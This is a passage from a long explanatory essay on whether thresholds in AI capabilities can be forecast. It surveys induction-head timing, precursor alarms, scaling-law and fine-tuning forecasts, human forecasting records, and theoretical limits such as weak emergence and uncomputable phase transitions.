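The formula can also make sizeable errors despite a high correlation over such a wide range. For the Pythia models, which trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts the change at about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked five Pythia models and found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at about 2.1 billion. Part of the gap is probably because Aoyama and colleagues date the change from the start of the rise and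 the saved checkpoints are far apart. An error of a factor of two would still be a good result for most forecasts of AI abilities.

The formula predicts when the heads form, but whether they form at all depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it the second time, then trained 60 models on different combinations of the two. When 10% of tokens were repeats, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however common the repeats were.

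In another experiment, with natural text, more repetition made the heads form more sharply but had no statistically significant effect on when they began to form. The estimated correlation with timing was −0.64, which is not small, and the experiment included only a few models, so more runs might well show that repetition makes the heads start forming earlier.

Longer contexts also don't bring the change sooner in every task. Here they reduced the number of updates needed, but in the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues the wait grew with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts give the model more text and more repeated pairs per update but also make the right earlier token harder to find, and that the task determines which effect is larger.

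### Warnings from inside a run

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to forecast individual runs by watching for a precursor. An induction head depends on an earlier component, a previous-token head, which lets each position in the text carry information about the token just before it. If the previous-token head forms first, its appearance might signal that an induction head is about to form. Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and he trained all his language models on one consumer graphics card, so the results need replication.

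Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, identical except for their random seeds. Induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. An alarm that went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10 gave a median of 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of the time from the start of training to the appearance of induction. He calibrated a 300-step forecast window on half the runs, and it contained the event in all 15 of the others. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

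Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new settings. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new set of word-pair frequencies. He also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in these runs.

The alarm failed when Howe designed a language to defeat it. In the original language, previous-token heads were useful only for copying repeated text. In the new one, the token before the current one also helped predict what came next, so networks had a separate reason to form these heads. Howe trained 10 networks that couldn't learn induction in this language, and the alarm went off in all 10. The networks did form the heads, but the heads no longer indicated that induction was coming.

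He fixed the rule by requiring a second signal at the same time, a slight improvement in the model's ability to copy. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the runs where induction appeared. Ten runs without a false alarm are weak evidence, however, because a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would produce the same result about 6% of the time.

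The delay of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the way to the event, about 84%, so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 gives a forecast. Howe tested a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time on five new runs at a different learning rate, and all five events fell inside it. The window is wide, since its end is 1.23 times its start, and the latest event in the original 30 runs took only 1.31 times as long as the earliest. It can be used with untried settings, though, where even the rough timing is unknown.

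Nobody has explained the 84%. It is a measured regularity that could be different for another ability or a larger model.

A signal that didn't require knowing the mechanism would be much more convenient. In his experiments on grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, Howe tried using general statistical properties of a network's internal activity. At first this signal seemed to give more than 34,000 steps of warning. In a follow-up test, it appeared in new runs that never learned to generalise, and he concluded that it had mostly been detecting his changes to the training procedure. He also tuned forecasters to avoid false alarms. They worked under familiar conditions but stopped giving warning when he changed how the networks were trained.

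### What a frontier model lacks

In all these successes, the researchers knew which ability they were looking for. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, can often do the same by choosing a specific ability to watch for, such as finding security flaws in software. But unlike parity, which a system either can or can't compute, finding security flaws probably combines many skills that are learned at different times.

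They also knew the relevant statistics of the data. In the perceptron the inputs were random, and Nam and colleagues set the frequency of every skill themselves. A frontier developer has all its training text and can count how often any pair of words recurs. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the training process is hidden, but real data have "defied simple characterization". No one has found the equivalent of p for finding security flaws, so Nam and colleagues' formula can't be applied to that skill.

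Knowing the mechanism is the condition developers are furthest from meeting. Howe could watch previous-token heads because earlier researchers had analysed models that had already learned induction. He says most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor. The false alarms in his altered language also show that a forecaster who recognises a component still needs to know what else it could be for.

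Most of the successful forecasts also relied on networks that had already crossed the threshold. Nam and colleagues used the first skill to predict when the others would appear, Aoyama and colleagues fitted their constants to models that had formed induction heads, and Howe calibrated his rule on 15 completed runs. Theorists, by contrast, derived the perceptron threshold from the structure of the problem alone. A forecaster would need that kind of calculation for an ability that no model has had, but so far it exists only for problems much simpler than language.

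If Howe's fraction carried over to a frontier model, the alarm for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run would come around day 50, and the forecast window would run from about day 56 to day 69. A developer could check such an alarm for false positives by training small models on data without whatever the ability depends on, which for induction is repeated text. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the developer would first have to work out what to remove.

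## How well have thresholds in large models been predicted in practice?

Developers and researchers forecast the abilities of large language models, usually by extrapolating from smaller models. These forecasts have worked best on tasks that small models can already do occasionally. For tasks on which every model still scores at chance, the best-tested method has worked only for models with up to about four times the compute. People who forecast by judgement have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise.

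### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known forecast while it was training GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes a short Python function and a computer checks whether it works. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

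OpenAI worked with the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. For a group of problems, the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law in training compute C:

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The constants α and k come from a fit to the smaller models. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the pass rate. A pass rate of 1% would rise to 10%, and a pass rate of 0.01% would rise to 1%.

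OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI forecast scores for these groups but not the overall score, which was 67%.

Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. The small models therefore already had a weak form of the ability, and OpenAI was forecasting how fast it would grow. A wholly new ability would most likely have shown up on the 15 problems that OpenAI left out.

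Extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person was right to take the bet given the odds. A good bet can lose, so the model has to judge the decision separately from the outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, much as stronger models did on the hard questions that Wu and Lo studied.

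### Counting one success in 100,000

OpenAI never fully disclosed its method for predicting capabilities, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) published their own method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model keeps answering the same question until an answer passes, up to 100,000 attempts. If it first succeeds on attempt K, its estimated success rate is 1/K. When that rate is low, a conventional test with one attempt per question would usually record zero.

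Many programs can solve the same problem and nobody can list them all, so the success rate can't be found by adding up the probabilities of correct answers, which would be quicker. Hu and colleagues assumed that the error on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The success rate is then about exp(−c × N^(−α)), so plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line.

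Researchers trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of the largest model in each series from those of the smaller ones. The tasks included some that other researchers had called emergent, such as Emoji Movie, in which a model has to name a film from a row of emoji.

| Task | Training text | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
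|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | code and general text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | code and general text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | code and general text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error reported in the paper's abstract is the best of the four and is surely partly due to luck. These predictions came from fitting each question separately, partly using the loss on the correct answers. A simpler fit to the average success rate was off by 9% to 21%. The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the amount of training text grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute.

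Hu and colleagues then tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the straight line. On the other three, the smallest models did not succeed once in 100,000 attempts.

The fact that a task takes several steps can't explain this acceleration. If the success rate on each step follows the law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits performance, so progress slows relative to the line. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several circuits that can do the same task, and that one that starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over. A curve based on two circuits fitted better, though curves with more adjustable numbers usually do, and they call their own check superficial. They fitted these five tasks afterwards rather than predicting them.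 Extending the straight line from the smaller models would have underestimated the performance of the larger ones.

### Bringing a threshold forward

Counting rare successes doesn't work on a multiple-choice test, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. For tasks of this kind, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a signal in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance when their pretraining loss was still too high for models without fine-tuning to do the task from a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the threshold came.

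They described the score with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues call this an emergence law. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for a model with no fine-tuning.

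For the test they used OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, which were all at or near chance, and used the two larger models to find the true thresholds. The forecasts for four tasks were all within 0.1 of the true loss. By hiding the later checkpoints, they then measured how far ahead a forecast could succeed:

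- MMLU, the exam in many subjects: 4.3 times the compute
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems: 3.9 times
- CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical: 2.3 times
- CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions: 1.9 times

This is close to the test that Fermi's measurements passed, but the forecasts here converged less neatly. On GSM8K, a forecast from earlier checkpoints succeeded, but one that used later checkpoints narrowly failed.

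A margin of 0.1 is also less strict than it sounds. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a harder set of programming problems that even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the time. They predicted a threshold at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would require a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). So a difference of 0.15 in loss can mean a model more than four times as large. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

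It is also unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network or just bring out an ability that is already there. Snell and colleagues expect the method to help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent, which are the tasks where people would most like a warning.

### Predicting one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in those scores. The first, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, this first number rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but some families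 needed much more compute than others to reach the same level.

They then fitted S-shaped curves that predicted scores on harder tasks from these three numbers. Wei and colleagues had called four of these tasks emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Curves fitted to weak models, many of them scoring barely above chance, often predicted where scores would rise in stronger models. Forecasts based on training compute were much worse, as expected given how differently model families use compute.

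Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and committed to checking them on models that didn't exist yet. By September they had tested the curves on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves predicted the scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, and few other forecasts of task scores have been tested this way.

But the curves take a model's benchmark scores as their input. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent by fitting a curve to weaker models and entering GPT-4's own scores in mathematics, programming and other subjects. This helps someone who has a new model but can't afford an expensive test. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, one must first predict its benchmark scores from its compute, and any error in those scores carries over into the forecast.

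More recent work looks for a signal in models that score zero. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and record how highly it ranks each token the expert wrote. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still assign a high probability to the crucial steps once it has seen the earlier ones. On tasks left out of the fit, this measure's ranking of 18 models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true order, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. The measure also predicted accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

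The "experts" in the ranking experiment were three leading AI models, so the abilities already existed. For an ability that no system has, people would have to write the solutions. That is feasible for a proof or a piece of code, but less so for a year-long research project.

### Why many scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice tests cause a problem that finer measurement alone doesn't solve. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of such scores step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks, including the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

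They began with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write. On about 90% of the science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 100%, ignoring everything else the model could write, only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

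Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has only one wrong option, and a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the wrong one 4%, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has doubled the probability of the right answer. A forecaster has to predict both probabilities, and the wrong option may become more likely just because the larger model has learned that it is a sensible thing to write.

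This finding also limits the argument that emergent abilities are a mirage. Switching to the Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's performance, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it didn't restore the relationship with compute, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to follow.

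The 39% is the share of tasks that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, not the chance that a forecast for a leading model will succeed. By that standard, a clean S-curve like those of Ruan and colleagues would have counted as irregular. The figure also comes from one collection of models and tasks. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores rose and fell in that collection but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second collection because the models' losses were too similar. A forecaster relying on one collection could therefore trust a trend that doesn't hold elsewhere or miss one that exists.

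Some trends may be missing because the small models were poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were more sensitive to these settings: about 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Forecasts of task scores often start from such losses, so poor tuning affects them too. Even after thorough tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and Lourie and colleagues recommend small experiments more for comparing designs than for predicting exact numbers.

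### Curves for reinforcement learning

All these methods deal mainly with pretraining. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and it is central to the reasoning models that raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as the compute C spent on this stage grows:

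R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. The fit generally leaves out the first 1,500 hours of processor time because the early results are erratic. The test problems are the same kind as the training problems.

The early part of such a curve contains little information about the ceiling. With R₀ = 0 and B = 1, a model with a ceiling of 60% and C_mid at 10 units has a pass rate of 5.5% after one unit of compute and 10.0% after two. A model with a ceiling of 90% and C_mid at 15.5 units has pass rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. Measurement noise would easily hide this difference, but after 100 units the first model has reached 55% and the second 78%.

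*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs end long before the curve levels off, and compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fit past results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning. This is a short forecasting range, and reinforcement learning has produced some of the biggest recent surprises.

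### Forecasts by judgement

Human forecasters can account for new training methods that curves fitted to past results leave out, but they have mostly underestimated progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal result, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

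Experts erred in the same direction on a hard coding benchmark, which makes it less likely that the earlier miss was just bad luck. Their median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but the best system reached 33%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what those leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The result favors Todd's own 2025 argument that AI might soon match people at most work, though he also judges that his numerical forecasts were too slow.

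AI Forecast Ledger, by contrast, had settled five predictions by early September 2026 and marked four as missed, all because AI advanced more slowly than predicted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Elon Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

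The site has no named author and collects the loudest predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It also doesn't contradict Todd. Three of the four misses were about paid work, while the Olympiad and coding benchmark forecasts were about test scores. Forecasters can predict dates that are too late for tests and too early for jobs if they underestimate both how quickly models improve and how long it takes to put them to use.

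Averages over many tests have been easier to forecast than single abilities. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, stayed close to its trend in 2026. In the same year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend that the UK's AI Security Institute had measured for cyberattack tasks. These results are compatible because a 40-point jump on one of twenty equally weighted tests raises the average by only two points. Someone who relied on the index would have been right about overall AI progress but unprepared for these models' ability to attack computer networks.

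### How much warning do these methods give?

Each method's reach in compute converts into time if training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate assumed earlier for scaling laws.

| Forecast | What the smaller models could do | Reach in compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | solve every included problem occasionally | 1,000 times | 4.3 years |
| Hu and colleagues, HumanEval | succeed in a small share of attempts | 2.6 times | 7 months |
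| Snell and colleagues, MMLU | no better than chance | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| Snell and colleagues, GSM8K | almost nothing | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| Snell and colleagues, CoLA | no better than chance | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| Snell and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | no better than chance | 1.9 times | 5 months |

OpenAI could not have made its forecast four years before GPT-4, despite the figure in the table, because the small models had to use the same training methods as GPT-4 and could be trained only once OpenAI had settled on those methods. The forecast probably gave only months of warning. The forecasts for reinforcement learning, and those of Patel and colleagues for accuracy later in training, give less warning because they cover only the rest of a run that has already started.

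Of these groups, only Snell and colleagues located thresholds using models that still scored at chance without fine-tuning, and they did so for short questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues, like OpenAI, predicted the growth of abilities that small models already had in a weak form.

Developers could try the same methods on cyberattacks, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. Counting rare successes would show progress long before an ordinary test did. But 100,000 attempts at a task that takes a model three hours would need about 34 years of running time, divided among however many copies the developer can run at once. And if the success rate accelerated, as it did on five of Hu and colleagues' tasks, extrapolating the early successes in a straight line would predict the threshold too late.

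## Is there a limit in principle to what theory could predict?

Many forecasts of AI abilities fail because researchers lack data or a good formula, and better work could fix that. A limit in principle would apply even to a forecaster who knew every rule of training and every word of the training text. Philosophers and physicists have described such limits in other systems. But it takes several further assumptions to conclude from those systems that nobody could foresee what the next AI model will be able to do.

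### When running it is the only way to find out

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers systems whose many small parts follow a known rule. He calls a large-scale fact about such a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the starting conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system, which means applying the rule step by step.

One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five cells, the glider, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone can work out that it will travel a million cells in four million steps. The R pentomino, which also has five cells, scatters debris and gliders across the grid, and nobody knows how to tell whether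 it will keep growing except by running it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

According to Bedau, even a vastly more powerful calculator would have to go through every step, though it would do so faster, so the limit isn't due to human weakness. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later philosophical paper, reports the objection that his definition captures only what people can know. Bedau's own example gives the objection some force, because he says only that there is no shortcut for the R pentomino "as far as anyone knows", and proving that no shortcut exists is much harder than failing to find one.

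In a language model, the parts are the weights, and the rule is the formula that adjusts them after each batch of text. The starting conditions are the random seed, the training text and its order. A weather service can simulate a storm without causing one, but simulating every step of a training run means carrying it out, which produces the trained model. If an ability were weakly emergent, the model's developer could still discover it by testing before release, but nobody could know about it before the model existed.

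Some abilities can clearly be predicted without running the model in question. Theorists calculated the perceptron's threshold without training a perceptron, and the formula for induction heads predicted roughly when they would form in models that weren't used to fit it. Zhao and colleagues' addition networks are a mixed case. Perhaps only running a particular network could have shown whether it would succeed, but a forecaster could have extrapolated the share that succeeded at each size.

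### Asking a coarser question

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much a forecaster can gain by giving up detail. They studied 256 systems even simpler than the Game of Life. Each system is a row of cells with value 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the rules produce patterns that look random. A system is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to compute every one of them.

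They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a simpler rule that could update these values without using the individual cells. The rule counted only if summarising the row and then applying the rule gave the same result as running the original system and then summarising.

Rule 146 produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and called a block full only if all three cells were 1. Each coarse step covers three steps of the original system, and a block is full at the next coarse step only if it and both its neighbours are full now. A run of eleven full blocks with no full block next to either end therefore loses one block from each end per coarse step and disappears after six coarse steps, or 18 original steps. A forecaster can work this out by counting, without knowing the patterns inside the other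 blocks.

This worked, in one form or another, for 240 of the 256 rules. The result is only mildly encouraging, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, since it can carry out any computation, but the predictable fact found about it was trivial: the sequence 01010 may be present at the start but never forms later.

A system can therefore be unpredictable in detail but predictable in some coarser respect, though perhaps not one that anybody cares about. A language model's loss, for example, follows a fairly simple curve, although nobody can predict the individual weights. The ability to find security flaws may or may not be predictable in this way. The large number of weights doesn't rule it out, since a glass of water contains far more molecules and its bulk behavior is still predictable.

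### Thresholds that small systems don't reveal

When a large system would take too much computation to simulate, researchers usually study a series of smaller ones. In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015), Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues constructed systems for which this method gives completely the wrong answer. Each system is a square grid of particles that interact only with their close neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. In the lowest-energy state, each particle has its own definite state until the grid exceeds a certain size, but in every larger grid the lowest-energy state is a quantum state that links particles across the whole grid.

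The spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a system out of its lowest-energy state, often shrinks as a system approaches a transition of this kind, but in these grids it stays constant up to the threshold. Someone who enlarged one of these grids row by row would therefore see no trend like the fall of R²/A towards zero that Fermi could watch as his pile grew.

| Possible states of each particle | Side of the grid at the threshold |
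|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | about 33 million |
| 10 | about 5.2 × 10^36534 |

The ordinary state corresponds to a pattern of coloured tiles whose touching edges must match. In the seven-state system, different rows of the pattern repeat every 3, 4 and 7 tiles, so they all line up only once every 84 tiles. This produces a particular arrangement of colours, and the researchers designed the interactions so that this arrangement adds energy. Only grids wider than 84 tiles have to contain it, and in those grids the quantum state has the lower energy.

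Extrapolation from small grids fails here, but theory can still predict the threshold, because somebody who understood the tile pattern could find it by working out the lowest common multiple of 3, 4 and 7. The two largest thresholds in the table are harder to calculate. In those systems, the tiles record the steps of a small computer program that runs for an extremely long time, and the energy penalty comes when the program stops. As the number of possible states increases, the thresholds in this family grow faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no formula could give all of them.

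*Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (Bausch, Cubitt and Watson, 2019) proves that no general method can calculate phase diagrams, even from a complete description of how a material's particles interact. A phase diagram is a map of which phase a material is in at each setting of something like pressure or magnetic field. The researchers designed a material with one adjustable setting that encodes the input to a computation. The material is in one phase if the computation eventually stops and in another if it runs for ever. A general method for calculating phase diagrams could therefore determine whether any computation eventually stops, and Alan Turing had shown that no program can do this for every possible program and input.

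### Do trained models resemble these cases?

Strict uncomputability can't apply to a single training run. The proof about phase diagrams concerns an infinitely large material, whereas a training run has a fixed number of steps, so a developer can always find out what it produces by completing it. At most, uncomputability could affect open-ended questions, such as whether an ability would ever appear at any scale. For the next model, the obstacle to finding out is the cost of the run.

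Thresholds that give no warning are a more serious possibility, because they can occur in finite systems. But the physicists built their examples to behave this way. Bausch and colleagues call their material "highly artificial" and don't know whether anything remotely natural has an uncomputable phase diagram. In their work on size-driven transitions, they acknowledge that extrapolating from small systems has often worked very well, and they think their effect is unlikely in the systems physicists normally simulate.

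Their examples prove that a long series of small cases isn't enough by itself to make extrapolation safe. They don't show how often extrapolation fails. For AI, we have to learn that from past results, which are mixed. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's coding results, but scores on most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined didn't change smoothly and predictably with loss.

There is some reason to expect more warning from a neural network than from the grids. The researchers designed the grids so that the energy penalty would not appear in any small one. Training, by contrast, adjusts weights in small steps that tend to reduce the error, which should favour abilities whose parts are useful before the whole is complete. In the parity networks that Barak and colleagues studied, the weights moved steadily towards the solution while the score stayed at chance.

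But a change seen in larger networks can be absent from small ones. One-layer transformers, for example, don't show the sudden gain in in-context learning that occurs in transformers with more layers. A theorist who understood how one attention head builds on another could have explained why a second layer matters, much as the tile pattern explains the number 84. In such a case, a forecaster needs to understand the mechanism, and taking more measurements is not enough.

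### What "emergent" would have to mean

To Bedau, calling something emergent means that deriving it from the rules takes a simulation. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use the word for something that makes prediction easier. They work in the tradition of complexity science, where a system has emergent properties if a short description of its large-scale behaviour predicts what it will do without tracking the small parts. Engineers can calculate how water flows from quantities like pressure and density while ignoring its molecules. (The two ideas can apply to the same system, since Bedau notes that a simulation can obscure a simpler large-scale explanation.)

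Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. By their standard, calling this surprising jump emergence would require evidence that the larger network had reorganised itself in a way that allowed a simpler description. They don't require a jump, since a smooth change can also produce a new organisation.

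Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. If the network really uses that representation, someone could predict its moves from the board position, even one it had never seen, without examining its weights. But another group described the network's internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb. In that case, the network might fail where none of the rules applies, and predicting its failures would require knowing most of the rules. Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the board representation.

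A short description of a finished network would help people predict how it handles unfamiliar tasks. To locate a threshold, they would also need to know how the quantities in that description change as networks grow. For the nuclear pile, physicists had both a short description, k, and an equation for the critical size.

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that "scale" is comparable to temperature in boiling water. Water molecules are simple and identical, and temperature is a single number. A language model gets its structure from a vast amount of human writing, and "scale" on a chart can mean the amount of that text, the number of parameters in the network, or both. They also consider the possibility that training more or less programs a network with what the text already contains. In that case, there may be no compact description to find, and a forecaster would have to know what is in the text.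 They say nobody can yet tell in advance which tasks need only a larger network and which need a reorganised one.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) try to give exact conditions for emergence in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*. They define emergent intelligence as occurring when performance approaches a limit as the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of training steps all grow without bound. They also derive conditions on the network's layers for a limiting network to exist. For example, beyond a certain depth, no block of layers may increase the distance between two inputs. They conclude that designs like GPT-2 meet these conditions but designs like GPT-1 don't.

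Even if the mathematics is right, this does little to help find a threshold. Performance can approach a mediocre limit, so the existence of a limit doesn't establish that a model can do anything in particular. It also doesn't determine the finite size at which an ability appears. In the case of the ten-state grids, an infinite grid behaves completely differently from any grid small enough to build.

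### The case for expecting a theory

None of these arguments shows that a theory of AI capabilities is impossible, and Simon and colleagues give reasons to expect at least part of one. Researchers in many sciences have to infer a system's governing equations from observations, but in deep learning people wrote the equations themselves. They can also record every weight at every step and repeat the experiment with one thing changed. The subject is hard because the network, the data and the training rule interact in complicated ways.

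Some theorists want laws that predict only aggregate quantities, and they expect to ignore most of the detail, as physicists do with gases. Networks of different designs often end up alike, which is encouraging because it suggests that the explanation probably depends on a few things they share. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. It is still uncertain whether networks' internal representations agree, since how similar they look depends on how researchers compare them.

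Theory has already helped developers scale up networks in at least one respect. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it again on a large network is expensive. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets developers find it on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one. But the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

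Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They point out that large models are recent, that many physicists and neuroscientists have joined the search, and that most major sciences took at least several decades to develop. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one component can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole, as with the learning rate.

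These are good answers to the claim that a theory is impossible, but they help less with predicting when a model will be able to run a research project. Simon and colleagues concede that there is a wide gap between their theory and a model's capabilities, which they expect the study of mechanisms inside networks to close. Even a finished theory of today's training methods might not cover a method that hasn't been invented yet.

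Theory could also come too late. Simon and colleagues mention the steam engine as a technology that preceded its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot published his theory of how efficient such an engine could be.

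## Do sudden jumps come from new insights, and can those be foreseen?

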